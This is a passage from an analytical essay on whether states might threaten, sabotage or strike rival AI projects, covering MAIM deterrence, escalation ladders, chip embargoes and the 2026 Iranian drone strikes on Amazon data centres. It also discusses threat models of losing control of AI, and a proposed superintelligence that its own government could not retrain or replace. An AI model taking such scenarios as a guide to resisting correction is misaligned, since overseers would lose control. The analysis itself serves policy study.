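An embargo would work slowly, though, because chips already in data centres would keep running, so it would limit only the next expansion. Amadori and colleagues name Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea as states that could delay a superpower's AI programme in this way, but they expect superpowers to build domestic supply chains within "a handful of years". An embargo would give them a strong reason to do so faster. After Japan tightened controls on exports of three chipmaking materials to South Korea in 2019, South Korean companies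 and their government invested in making the materials at home and buying them elsewhere.

An embargo would hurt the exporter immediately. Taiwan and South Korea earn much of their income from chips, and both rely on the United States for protection. A Taiwanese government that cut off American AI companies would risk losing the support it needs against China. The Netherlands is safer from invasion, but ASML's most advanced machines use a light source made in San Diego, which the United States could withhold in response to a Dutch embargo. If both countries withheld supplies, the United States could probably hold out longer because its economy is larger.

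### States that host data centres, and states with no such lever

A host government can stop a data centre on its own soil without missiles, by cutting the power or sending the police. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is a prominent host. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* sets out four strategies: specialising in part of the supply chain, siding with one AI superpower, sharing control with other countries, or hedging by using AI from several. The UAE sided with the United States, and used its capital, energy and location to get access to advanced models. Chatham House calls the UAE dependent on US technology but "a valued partner, not a vassal state".

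That kind of leverage is more useful for winning favourable terms than for stopping research. The United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025). A host that seized one site would take a small part of the American total. The owner could move the work elsewhere and would be unlikely to build in that country again. The seizure would also worry other investors, which matters a great deal to a country that presents itself as a safe place for foreign money.

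Hosting American data centres can also make a country a target. A state that wants to damage American AI without bombing American soil might prefer to strike one in the Gulf. The host would then bear the damage from a dispute over research it doesn't control.

Most states have no arsenal, no control over the chip supply and no important data centres. They can attempt a cyberattack, but hacking makes a poor threat for the reasons Lindsay and Gartzke gave. They would have better prospects if they acted together, and *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes that they do so through a binding agreement. Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow, would rather have allied democracies build their own frontier models, which he thinks would cost about $500 billion over four years, according to Reed. If that worked, those democracies would no longer lag behind and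 would have less need to threaten anyone.

### China, a near-peer

China has much more to lose from an attack than Russia does, because it could still catch up. If progress is fairly slow, or if Chinese spies can keep stealing the leader's models, the United States may never get far enough ahead to dominate. Delaney gives this as one reason China might not attack, along with fear of retaliation, especially after a missile strike on US soil. But he notes that China's shortage of computing power could leave it behind even if it had copies of the same models.

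He estimates how likely China is to attack by splitting the question into stages. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States builds superintelligence alone. If China does expect that, he gives a 60% chance that it will delay American AI by at least six months, through anything from cyberattacks to strikes. If it does, he puts the chance that the United States will back down to avoid a world war at 60%. Multiplying the three gives about a 25% chance that all of this happens.

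The first two numbers alone give a 42% chance that China does serious damage to American AI work, whatever Washington does next. This is far above the low probability of war that Burdette and Demelash expect, but much of the gap could be because Delaney includes sabotage that nobody admits to, which need not start a war. His numbers are also personal judgements, and he is open about the weakest one. He thinks the strategic case for an attack is strong but that Chinese institutions may find it hard to act on.

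The estimate depends heavily on whether China believes that it is about to lose. According to Delaney, influential people in China are more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's kind of AI model will lead to superintelligence. If they are wrong, an American breakthrough might surprise China and leave it no time to make a threat. If they change their minds early, China would have time either to catch up or to attack. Russia has a simpler choice because it can hardly catch up, but it also has less to gain from a delay, since it can't use the extra time.

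### The last chance to strike and the Vassal's Wager

Amadori and colleagues make the most detailed argument that falling behind in AI leads to war. They assume that no international agreement prevents dangerous AI development, and they focus on cases where AI progresses quickly, automates most AI research and produces major military capabilities. One of them, Andrea Miotti, founded ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

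In such a case, they argue, one factor decides everything else, namely how good a country's best AI is at AI research. The best AI makes the fastest improvements, so the leader's advantage keeps growing until it becomes a decisive strategic advantage. Superpowers see this coming and race, with heavy state support. The paper's online summary lists three ways the race can end:

- One superpower wins and gains a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else.
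- People lose control of powerful AI systems, leading to human extinction or permanent disempowerment.
- A superpower that is losing the race attacks the leader's AI programme and starts a major war.

The third outcome requires the losing side to know that it is losing. If progress is easy to predict, or the leader fails to hide its work, the others eventually see that waiting means total defeat. They then have one last chance to stop the leader by force.

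This step has two weak points. A strike that only delays the project is much less attractive, as the earlier worked example showed. The argument also implies that a leader could lower the risk of attack by hiding its progress, but secrecy might alarm rivals just as much. Katzke and Futerman also thought a project of this size would be hard to hide anyway.

A lead in AI also might not keep growing. RAND's model of competing blocs tracks how advanced their AI is, how widely they use it, and how much hardware and capital they have. Under some conditions the blocs move towards balance, and under others the gap becomes irreversible. A lead can grow because better AI speeds up AI research, but also because profits from widespread use pay for further investment. RAND stresses that many key factors remain deeply uncertain. A lead that grows through faster AI research alone is therefore one possibility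 among several, though it is the one a worried government would plan for.

The attackers in this scenario are superpowers. Amadori and colleagues don't think that middle powers can reliably deter a race, whether by withholding supplies or by making nuclear threats. That leaves middle powers with a strategy the paper calls the Vassal's Wager, which is to ally with one superpower and hope that it wins. For the strategy to succeed, the superpower has to reach superintelligence first, keep control of it, avoid a devastating war on the way, and afterwards respect its ally's sovereignty when nobody can force it to. If each of these four conditions had a 70% chance of being met, independently of the others, all four would be met only about 24% of the time.

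A neutral country would face most of the same risks as an ally. A runaway AI system or a world war would hurt it too, and it would also have to hope for mercy from the winner. The only additional bet an ally makes is on which superpower wins. It gives up some independence for a better chance of being treated well by one possible winner, and probably a worse chance with the other. This may be a reasonable trade for Japan or Britain, which already depend on the United States. The argument is a stronger case against letting the race happen than against choosing a side.

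Amadori and colleagues say less about a world in which AI stops improving before it can automate research, but they still see danger there. Weaker AI might undermine nuclear deterrence. Even without superintelligence or an attack, a middle power's government would lose diplomatic leverage if foreign companies automated much of the country's economy.

### How middle powers might keep some leverage

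Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published a more hopeful plan in 2026. It expects US companies to develop superintelligence, probably before anyone else, but thinks the outcome of the contest with China is uncertain enough that the US needs help. It therefore proposes that allies such as Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the European countries help the US and insist on access to frontier AI for their companies and armed forces in return.

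Much of the plan is ordinary bargaining. Allies would host secure data centres, buy AI services, invest in the companies and support US foreign policy. They would also build factories, robots and batteries, which become more valuable as AI improves. Forethought hopes that the owners of these assets, rather than AI companies, will earn most of the profit from AI. If they do, middle powers could stay fairly rich and strong without frontier models.

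Forethought proposes that, if the United States refuses, its allies threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. It admits that this is far outside what governments would consider now. Taiwan would find the threat very hard to make, since China claims the island as its territory. Japan and South Korea would be strengthening a neighbour they fear. The Netherlands could make the threat with less danger to itself, though it would lose American goodwill.

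In a later, more extreme step, allies would demand "kill switches" on US data centres that would let them destroy the centres if Washington broke its promise of access. Forethought credits the idea to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and mentions the related idea of putting data centres somewhere easy to attack, such as space. The purpose is to deal with the commitment problem. A United States with superintelligence might no longer need its allies, so they want a way to hurt it even then.

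Such a switch might make an American promise believable, but the United States would first have to agree to give several foreign governments the power to wreck its most valuable industry. An enemy might steal that power, or an ally might use it to extract further concessions. The United States could also build more data centres beyond the switch's reach, so the allies would need to know where all of its advanced chips were.

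Forethought also advises middle powers to keep a nuclear second-strike capability, though not with the aim of using it. The weapons would give them more bargaining power in a second stage, when they would demand a superintelligence designed to refuse to crush them. Among these allies, only Britain and France have nuclear weapons, so a country like Japan would have to build its own or rely on someone else's. Forethought acknowledges that the second stage would be difficult. For the safeguard to hold, the US government must be unable to retrain, replace or destroy the AI system, which would mean permanently transferring political and military power to it. Checking that the government had lost this ability would be like predicting who would win a civil war.

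Forethought and Amadori and colleagues differ on the value of the chip supply mostly because of timing. Forethought wants allies to use their leverage over the chip supply during a rapid take-off in AI, while Amadori and colleagues expect that leverage to disappear in a few years. It would last long enough to matter if superintelligence comes within those years. If superintelligence takes much longer, the leverage fades, though allies would have more time to adapt.

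Either way, waiting weakens the allies. Forethought says so and urges them to press their demands constantly. Like a losing superpower considering an attack, though in a milder position, they have reason to act while they still can. The drawbacks Forethought lists for stronger middle powers include a greater risk of war, more intense competition, and the chance that alerting governments to AI would speed up the race.

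### Reasons to make no threat

Many lagging states are allies of the leader, which changes what they fear. Japan or South Korea may see better American AI as better protection against China and North Korea. An alliance also gives the stronger partner ways to restrain the weaker one. When Britain and France invaded Egypt in 1956, the US government put pressure on the pound, and Britain soon withdrew. A European government that threatened American data centres would have to consider the risk to its weapons supplies, intelligence sharing and trade.

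A government may also decide that it can do well enough with AI built by others. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian institute oiip, notes that open models have repeatedly caught up with frontier models within months. It concludes that states outside the contest for global dominance can get sufficient AI without building frontier models. This depends on leading companies failing to prevent their models from being imitated cheaply. A delay of a few months would matter more if automated research sped up progress, but a country that wants AI to improve its hospitals and tax offices may still find the delay acceptable.

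Some middle powers gain from dealing with rival great powers. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) describes how South Korea, Singapore and India delay and hedge, align with a great power on some matters but not others, and help rival systems of AI rules converge. An open threat would undermine this strategy, because the United States would be less willing to accept a country that had threatened force to stop American AI as a broker or a customer.

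Leicht doubts that being a customer is safe for long. He argues that once frontier AI becomes essential to the economy, the countries that own it will pull further ahead. One of them might then want land, a military base or a resource from a weaker country, which would have little economic leverage to refuse.

A country whose banks and power grid run on American AI could lose access within hours of threatening an American data centre. Forethought hopes that heavy use of AI would protect allies, because the companies would lose a large market by cutting them off. But a cutoff would probably hurt the country more, because the company would lose some of its revenue while the country would lose a service its economy depends on.

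Russia uses less American technology, so it has less to lose from losing access to it. If Russia made a threat, the United States would more likely treat its AI companies as military assets, bury or scatter their data centres, and share less about their progress, so Russia would know less about a project it already feared.

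## How a threat against an AI project could be carried out and escalate

Before firing a missile, a government that wanted to stop a rival's AI project could spy on it, secretly sabotage its work or openly attack its computers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) introduced Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a theory of deterrence built around these options. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI, a company that prepares training data.

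### Sabotage as the default

Hendrycks and his co-authors predict that if one state races for superintelligence, its rivals will try to disable the project rather than wait. The rivals' survival is at risk if the state loses control of the superintelligence, and also if it keeps control, because it could then overpower them. The co-authors consider sabotage fairly easy, and conclude that the AI superpowers are already in this position without having signed or announced anything.

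The case for deterring AI projects by threatening sabotage is stronger on how easy sabotage would be than on how governments will behave. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. Most laboratories have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. But Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, finds that neither Washington nor Beijing seems to be treating sabotage as a deterrent so far. If so, the threat is not yet deterring either government. American officials expect to stay ahead, while Chinese experts mostly see a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model.

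Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change, because spies and military hackers routinely prepare operations against rivals' technology and ideas about acceptable conduct tend to adapt to strategic circumstances. They note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. They may well be right, but that would make MAIM a possible future rather than a description of the present. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, had complained that the original paper left unclear whether it was predicting sabotage or recommending it. Hendrycks and Khoja separate the two more clearly. They describe "unstructured preemption" as the default and propose measures to make it less dangerous.

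The possible attacks form an escalation ladder with five broad rungs:

1. Espionage, to learn how far the project has got. Spies might also steal the model itself, which would narrow the gap without damaging anything.
2. Covert sabotage, which degrades the project's work while hiding who is responsible, much as the Stuxnet worm damaged Iranian centrifuges.
3. Overt cyberattacks on the project's data centres or their power supply.
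4. Physical strikes on data centres or power plants.
5. Wider hostilities, in which the attacker threatens things that have nothing to do with AI.

The attacker is meant to start with less severe actions and escalate only if the rival continues its AI project. Each step shows how strongly the attacker objects and leaves time to negotiate. Delaney's similar list includes killing researchers and ends with nuclear weapons. He thinks the more severe actions are much less likely.

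The rungs of the escalation ladder are not evenly spaced. States hack each other all the time, but Delaney observes that a missile strike on another country's civilian AI project lies far outside accepted practice. The two sides might also put the rungs in a different order. An attacker could regard hacking a power station as milder than bombing a remote data centre because hacking involves no explosives. The victim would probably disagree if the power cut reached hospitals. One side cannot solve this problem by drawing up a ladder on its own. Manzo found the same problem with satellites.

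Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want rivals to discuss the escalation ladder in advance, and they propose other measures to keep the arrangement stable. States would watch each other's projects and learn to tell dangerous ones from ordinary commercial services, so that nobody attacked a data centre that only ran chatbots. They would build AI data centres far from cities, so that a strike killed fewer people, and develop better means of sabotage, so that they could stop a project without bombing it. They would also avoid protecting their own projects so heavily that rivals became alarmed.

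That last measure would require a leading state to leave some of its most valuable property open to attack, in the hope that rivals would then feel less need to attack it. Delaney points out that a state that prefers MAIM to a race should not aim for the highest level of cybersecurity at its laboratories. But Hendrycks and colleagues also want to keep powerful AI away from terrorists, so the same laboratories would need defences that stopped criminals but let foreign intelligence services through. Companies would also object to leaving their trade secrets within reach of competitors.

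### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), under which each nuclear power can absorb an attack and still destroy the attacker. MAD depends on retaliation, so a state has to carry out its threat only if another state attacks first. Under MAIM, the state making the threat would attack first, to stop the AI project of a rival that had attacked nobody.

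Hendrycks and Khoja call carrying out such a threat preemption and compare it with US action against Iran's nuclear programme. By the usual definitions, most such action would be preventive, because the threat would not yet be imminent. They would answer that a state about to have sole control of superintelligence is an imminent threat, and that seeking such dominance can itself count as an act of war. A government that shared their expectations might accept this argument, but it would not persuade a government that saw a company building a better commercial product.

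Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) identified another problem in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary published within days of the MAIM paper. A state loses its AI programme whether it gives in to the threat or defies it and is attacked, so it may as well carry on and hope that the attack fails or never comes.

For illustration, suppose a government values winning the race at 100 and would spend 5 on the attempt. Let *s* be the chance that a rival attacks the project and succeeds in stopping it. Racing is then worth 100(1 − *s*) − 5. If stopping voluntarily is worth nothing, the government races unless *s* is above 95%, and few saboteurs could guarantee so high a chance.

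Two things would lower this figure. The attack could do extra damage, *D*, beyond the loss of the project. Or stopping could bring some benefit, *R*, for example because the rival agreed to stop as well. The government then prefers to stop when

*s* > (95 − *R*)/(100 + *D*).

| Extra damage (*D*) | Benefit of stopping (*R*) | Chance of successful sabotage needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 95% |
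| 50 | 0 | 63% |
| 0 | 30 | 65% |
| 50 | 30 | 43% |

In this example, an offer of mutual restraint worth 30 is almost as effective as a threat of additional damage worth 50, and it carries less risk of war. The offer works only if the government believes it, so the commitment problem applies here too.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state that races anyway. The state would have to spend money on protection instead of research. It might choose less alarming methods if its rivals tied their threats to the most dangerous ones. If it ignored every warning, its rivals would at least have clearer evidence of its intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja also regard deterrence as a route to agreement, because states are unlikely to accept voluntary limits unless somebody can detect and stop violations. These benefits are real but more modest than preventing a bid for dominance,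 and a rival that felt sure of another state's hostile intentions might move closer to war.

Wildeford and Delaney compared MAIM with nuclear deterrence more systematically. They listed seven conditions that make MAD work and judged that four are missing under MAIM and three are uncertain:

| Condition behind nuclear deterrence | Wildeford and Delaney's judgement of MAIM |
|---|---|
| A clear act to respond to | Missing |
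| Attacks are visible as they arrive | Missing |
| The victim knows who attacked | Missing |
| The means of retaliation survive a first strike | Uncertain |
| Retaliation almost always succeeds | Uncertain |
| States rarely lose control of the weapons | Uncertain |
| Both sides understand all this | Missing |

Hendrycks and Khoja think this is the wrong test, since MAIM doesn't rest on retaliation. They have a point about the fourth condition, because a state that plans to act first does not need forces that can survive an attack. The other conditions are harder to dismiss. Any threat works better if the target knows what would trigger it and believes it would succeed.

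### Seeing what a rival is doing

To sabotage a dangerous project in time, a government has to know that the project exists and how close it is to success. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold 2025) describes two ways to get this wrong. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing service and wrongly conclude that it was surging ahead, which could start a needless conflict. Or they might learn about a new kind of model architecture too late, which could let a rival win.

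Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, thinks that chips and data centres, the easiest things to count, may be poor guides to progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that cost much less to develop than leading American models. The company partly credited better algorithms, which satellites can't photograph as they can buildings. Senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

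Progress may also come in bursts that end before intelligence agencies understand them, and it may be spread across a dozen or more laboratories. Each government would have reason to make its own programme look less advanced than it is. Even successful spying could make matters worse, because the state being spied on could not tell whether an agent stole files to monitor its project or to copy it.

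Even a good intelligence agency can raise more false alarms than correct ones when the threat it looks for is rare. Suppose there is a 5% chance in any given year that a rival is making a secret dash for superintelligence, and that an agency detects 90% of such dashes but raises a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. It will sound the alarm correctly in 4.5% of all years (0.05 × 0.9) and wrongly in 9.5% (0.95 × 0.1). Only about a third of its alarms will be real, so a government that attacked at every alarm would usually be attacking a harmless project.

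Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility raises the risk of conflict, but they blame the race itself, arguing that states would misjudge each other's AI projects even if nobody had ever proposed MAIM. That is true, but a government's response to a false alarm depends on its plans. A false alarm might lead a government that relied on sabotage to start a war, while one that relied on catching up would waste money. The reply therefore works only if governments would have planned sabotage anyway, and Mazarr disputes that sabotage is the default.

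They also say that most projections allow months or years between the start of fully automated research and superintelligence, long enough for a rival to notice and act. They want states to build up inspections and other verification methods over time. Until then, a government would have to rely on spies, and even the leading state may struggle to interpret developments at home. Participants in RAND exercises run by Predd and colleagues wanted the US government to be able to judge quickly whether AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage.

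### Where to draw the line

Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line they call an "intelligence recursion," meaning AI research and development that runs entirely without people, as opposed to research in which AI assists them. They chose it because it is the most likely way for a lead of a few months to become an overwhelming one. It is also the stage at which a developer is most likely to lose control, since AI systems would be designing their successors with little supervision. That risk would give even the developer's allies reason to object.

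The definition is clear, but a laboratory might hand a little more of its research to AI every month while people continued to set goals and approve budgets. Even the laboratory would find it hard to say when the research became fully autonomous, and it would be harder for a foreign government that had to infer this from the laboratory's electricity use. Wildeford and Delaney call this the salami-slicing problem, because each step is too small to justify a response.

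Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to arrive at different times in different fields, with many of its benefits taking years to turn into factories or weapons. If so, no single moment would give one state absolute power, and rivals would have no good moment to attack and less reason to do so. He concedes that leaders might act on the opposite belief, or that one dramatic threshold might appear after all.

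MIRI's *Refining MAIM* raises the opposite worry, that events could move too fast. It argues that threats of this kind work only if there is some level of progress that rivals can watch for and interrupt in time, and that MAIM in its present form does not meet the conditions for stable deterrence. David Abecassis warned that a recursion might last only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states could then agree on an earlier line with a wider safety margin. A limit on the size of training runs, for example, would be easier to observe than a recursion, but it would also forbid a lot of harmless work and give the target more reason to refuse.

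They also answer that red lines needn't be precise. US generals have indicated that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threshold. Laws also use vague words such as "reasonable" and still influence what people do.

Neither comparison carries over very well. When a power grid fails, the whole country notices, whereas a recursion would take place inside a company's buildings. "Reasonable" works in law because a court decides what it means and both parties have to accept the ruling. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that, if talks fail, a state can use an early act of sabotage to tell its rival that a line has been crossed. By then the threat has failed to prevent the crossing, and the message works only if the victim draws the intended conclusion.

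### Covert attacks

Wildeford and Delaney worry that advanced AI could imitate the coding style and working habits of another country's hackers, so that a victim could not tell whom to punish. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM doesn't depend on identifying the attacker, because a company's managers have a reason to avoid a project if they expect someone to wreck it, whoever the attacker is.

This is a fair answer if the aim is only to make dangerous projects fail. It fits less well with the rest of their scheme, in which a state uses mild sabotage to express its discomfort and show that it is willing to go further. An anonymous attack can't send that message, because the victim doesn't know who is behind it. The victim might even mistake well-hidden sabotage for an ordinary technical fault, repair the damage and carry on. To send the message, the attacker has to give up some of the secrecy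 that made the operation safe.

Secrecy also lets other countries interfere. Russia could sabotage an American project and leave Washington to suspect China. Hendrycks and Khoja mention that states with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting or stealing their rivals' best models. Such a state might welcome a conflict between the United States and China.

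### Hiding and hardening AI projects

A state that expects sabotage will also try to protect itself. It might split a training run between many sites, move computers underground or tighten security at its laboratories. Wildeford and Delaney add that owners can rebuild a destroyed data centre and move their work elsewhere in the meantime. If attacks look unlikely to succeed, the threat of them becomes a weaker deterrent.

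Hendrycks and Khoja answer that such protection would be slow and expensive, and that a state that spent heavily on it would fall behind in the race. This argument is strongest when the race is close, because a leader with plenty of time and money could fortify its projects and still stay ahead. They also want states to treat heavy fortification as a provocation in itself. In their view, a state that fortifies its projects, refuses talks and ignores mild sabotage has revealed its intentions.

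However, a company may have an innocent reason to protect a data centre, such as daily attacks by criminals. The rule could also create a reason to strike early. If a rival began work on an underground site that would be safe from attack in two years, a worried government would feel pressure to attempt sabotage before then.

Several RAND analysts draw the opposite lesson from the Cold War. Mazarr argues that peace held because neither side could launch a successful first strike, and that MAIM reverses this logic. He proposes that AI infrastructure be dispersed, hidden and defended so that nobody could expect to cripple it, and that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also draw on the developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry. They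 want to deter conflict by making the AI ecosystem more resilient, which would also avoid slowing American progress.

The disagreement is about which danger is worse. Resilience makes sense if the main risk is that a frightened government attacks a project that would never have given anyone absolute power. If the project might deliver that power or escape its makers' control, vulnerability makes more sense, because outsiders could not stop a well-protected project. Mazarr expects gradual progress and Hendrycks thinks a sudden leap is possible, so each has chosen the policy that suits his forecast. Delaney makes the same split, recommending that those who prefer MAIM keep data centres remote and exposed, and that those who prefer an American race harden them and threaten severe retaliation.

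### When the victim hits back

An attacker also has to consider retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging non-nuclear strategic attack, including a cyberattack. China would have to consider that possibility before it disabled an American AI project by hacking, and even more so before it fired a missile. The United States could therefore deter China from carrying out the sabotage it had threatened in order to deter the project.

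Hendrycks and Khoja use this same kind of American threat to show that vague red lines work. If it deters rivals from attacking the power grid, it might also deter them from attacking a data centre's power supply. Their evidence that vague red lines work would then also be evidence against the third rung of MAIM's ladder.

Proponents of MAIM say that it doesn't depend on retaliation, but the victim of an attack might still retaliate. They add that a state would signal beforehand what would provoke severe sabotage, escalate in steps, and keep talking with its rival about what is off limits. This would probably prevent some misunderstandings, but it might also give the victim time to prepare, and a government that had publicly escalated several times would find it embarrassing to back down.

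The RAND commentary doubts that the upper rungs of the escalation ladder are practical. Mazarr recalls that he and his co-authors argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Delaney replies that AI computing is currently very centralised, so a few sites may matter far more than the rest. The number of sites a state would have to hit depends on whether it wanted to cripple the whole industry or interrupt one very large training run.

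RAND's most serious objection is that constant threat could create "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would study the other's research with an intensity "verging on paranoia" and be ready to strike on ambiguous evidence. Arnold describes how that might lead to an attack. A government that believes it is close to superintelligence expects its rival to strike, so it considers striking first. The rival can work this out and has a reason to strike even sooner. Similarly, in Root's game-theory model for RAND, when each side chooses only once, both end up sabotaging each other, and the option of a preemptive strike makes the situation less stable. Real governments deal with each other repeatedly, which gives them more reason to hold back.

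The threat could also make a state hurry. If superintelligence would protect its owner from attack, as Rehman and colleagues suggest, the safest course for a state close to building it is to finish quickly. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes an incentive to launch an unfinished and unsafe system to keep a rival from launching first. A race without MAIM has the same fault, as Hendrycks and Khoja would point out, but the prospect of a bombing adds a deadline, since the state would need to finish before the attack.

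### What Delaney's estimate measures

Delaney reached his figure of about 25% by multiplying a 70% chance that China fears near-total disempowerment, a 60% chance that it attacks and a 60% chance that the United States retreats. He defines near-total disempowerment as the Communist Party losing power or China ceasing to be a great power.

Delaney's 25% is the chance that all three steps happen: China becomes alarmed, it attacks effectively, and the United States gives way. Delaney describes it as the chance that MAIM slows AI development by six months or more, but the second step already includes a delay of that length, and the first two steps together come to 42%.

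Delaney's calculation leaves out the case in which deterrence works best, where American leaders expect sabotage and decide not to race, so China has no reason to attack. He mentions this possibility, but in his calculation the second step would fail and the case would count against MAIM. His numbers also imply about a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4), which he doesn't single out, that China seriously damages American AI work and the United States refuses to back down. Most of the danger of a larger war comes from this outcome, although Washington might simply rebuild.

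Delaney treats the three steps as "largely independent", although he also calls his figures conditional. If each figure already assumes that the earlier steps have happened, multiplying them is correct whether or not the steps are independent. The product would be unreliable if the last figure, 60%, is a general impression of American resolve. As Delaney notes, China would be more likely to attack if it expected America to give in, so American resolve in the cases where China attacks would not be typical.

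Suppose that the US government is equally likely to be timid or defiant, and that Beijing can tell which. If it is timid, China attacks 90% of the time and the United States would back down 90% of the time. If it is defiant, both chances are 30%. The average chance is therefore 60% for each step, and multiplying those averages gives a 36% chance that China attacks and the United States backs down. The actual chance is 45%, the average of 81% for a timid government and 9% for a defiant one. After multiplying by the 70% chance of the first step, the final estimate is about 32% instead of 25%.

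The United States could also be less likely to back down in the situations where China is more likely to attack. Delaney thinks that attacks on American AI would seem less outlandish if war had already broken out over Taiwan. In such a war, the United States might also be less willing to give in. If the chance that China attacks is 90% in wartime and 30% in peacetime, and the chance that the United States backs down is 30% in wartime and 90% in peacetime, then both events happen in only 27% of cases. The final estimate falls to about 19%. These assumptions are extreme, but they leave all of Delaney's averages unchanged. His estimate is best read as perhaps one in five to one in three, for one particular chain of events.

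### The Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centres

Iran showed that the physical steps of the escalation ladder are feasible on 1 March 2026, when its drones damaged three Amazon Web Services data centres. Amazon said the next day that drones had "directly struck" two sites in the United Arab Emirates, and that a strike near a third site, in Bahrain, had damaged infrastructure there, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, counts all three as hit by drones or missiles, but Amazon's account is more specific.

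Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026) relates that Amazon reported structural damage and interruptions to the power supply. Cloud providers divide a region into separate zones so that customers can keep working if one fails. Two of the three zones in the Emirates went offline, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026) reported that the damage impaired services that businesses, financial institutions and government bodies relied on. Banking, payments, ride-sharing and food delivery failed for some customers. Amazon began restoring service but warned that recovery would be "prolonged" because of the physical damage.

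Iran was already at war when the data centres were hit. US and Israeli strikes had killed its supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, and Iran had responded with a barrage of drones and missiles against the Gulf states, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes* (2026). Iranian state media later said the data centre in Bahrain was attacked because it supported the US military, according to Torre News' *Amazon's Bahrain data center targeted by Iran for support of U.S. military* (2026).

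The US military runs the unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude on AWS, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, which also reports that Iran threatened other data centres in the region. The military did not disclose whether the strikes affected its operations.

The attack supports Hendrycks and Khoja on one important point, because a country without frontier AI used drones to disable large commercial data centres that their owner could not quickly repair. It also supports the advice to keep AI data centres apart from civilian services, since much of the disruption affected people trying to pay bills or order taxis. The two host countries suffered the damage even though the quarrel was mainly with the United States and Israel.

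The strikes, however, are weak evidence about AI development. They hit general cloud facilities within easy reach of Iran, and none of the reports describes a delay to a frontier model. A state that wanted to slow American AI would have to reach data centres in the United States, which are much farther away and which Washington would defend as its own territory.

Iran was also not trying to compel anyone to stop building AI, which would have required a demand. The reported justification for the strikes was that the data centres were supporting a military then fighting Iran, whereas MAIM would have a state attack a project because of what it might become later. Iran had much less to lose from escalation than a state at peace would have. The United States and Israel had already bombed it and killed its leader, so the war had begun before Iran struck an Amazon building. Later American attacks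 on Iran are therefore not evidence of how the United States would respond to a strike on a data centre in peacetime.

The strikes may still change what governments consider possible. Wildeford and Delaney had written that launching missiles at data centres was "beyond the pale". The Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, calls the March attack the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of this size, according to Tom's Hardware. When armies and banks use the same data centres as AI developers, a government that wants to stop an AI project can claim to be attacking a military target. Its victim may find it hard to tell which motive came first.

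## When states threatened or considered attacks on nuclear programmes

The closest precedents for attacking an AI project are cases where governments feared a rival's nuclear research and considered destroying it. Most of these governments did not attack. The American cases are the best known because US archives have released many of the documents.

### The Soviet bomb

From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned for nuclear disarmament, wanted the West to use this monopoly while it lasted to press Moscow to accept international control of atomic energy, and to go to war if Moscow refused. This was compellence, and Russell hoped the threat alone would work. He denied for some years that he had held this view, but admitted it in a 1959 BBC interview, saying that nobody can make such a threat without being prepared to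 have his bluff called.

Russell reasoned that a war with nuclear weapons on both sides would be far worse than one fought immediately. That is true, but it justifies an early war only if the later one is likely.

The military option was also weaker than it looked. The United States had only about 50 bombs in 1948. A secret Pentagon study, the Harmon report of May 1949, estimated that the planned atomic offensive against 70 Soviet cities could kill 2.7 million people but would not force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe, where America's allies would have suffered the consequences.

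US intelligence on the Soviet programme was also poor. In July 1949 the CIA thought that the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb by mid-1953. The first Soviet test came eight weeks later. A president who relied on that estimate to attack just before the Soviet Union got the bomb would have attacked years too late.

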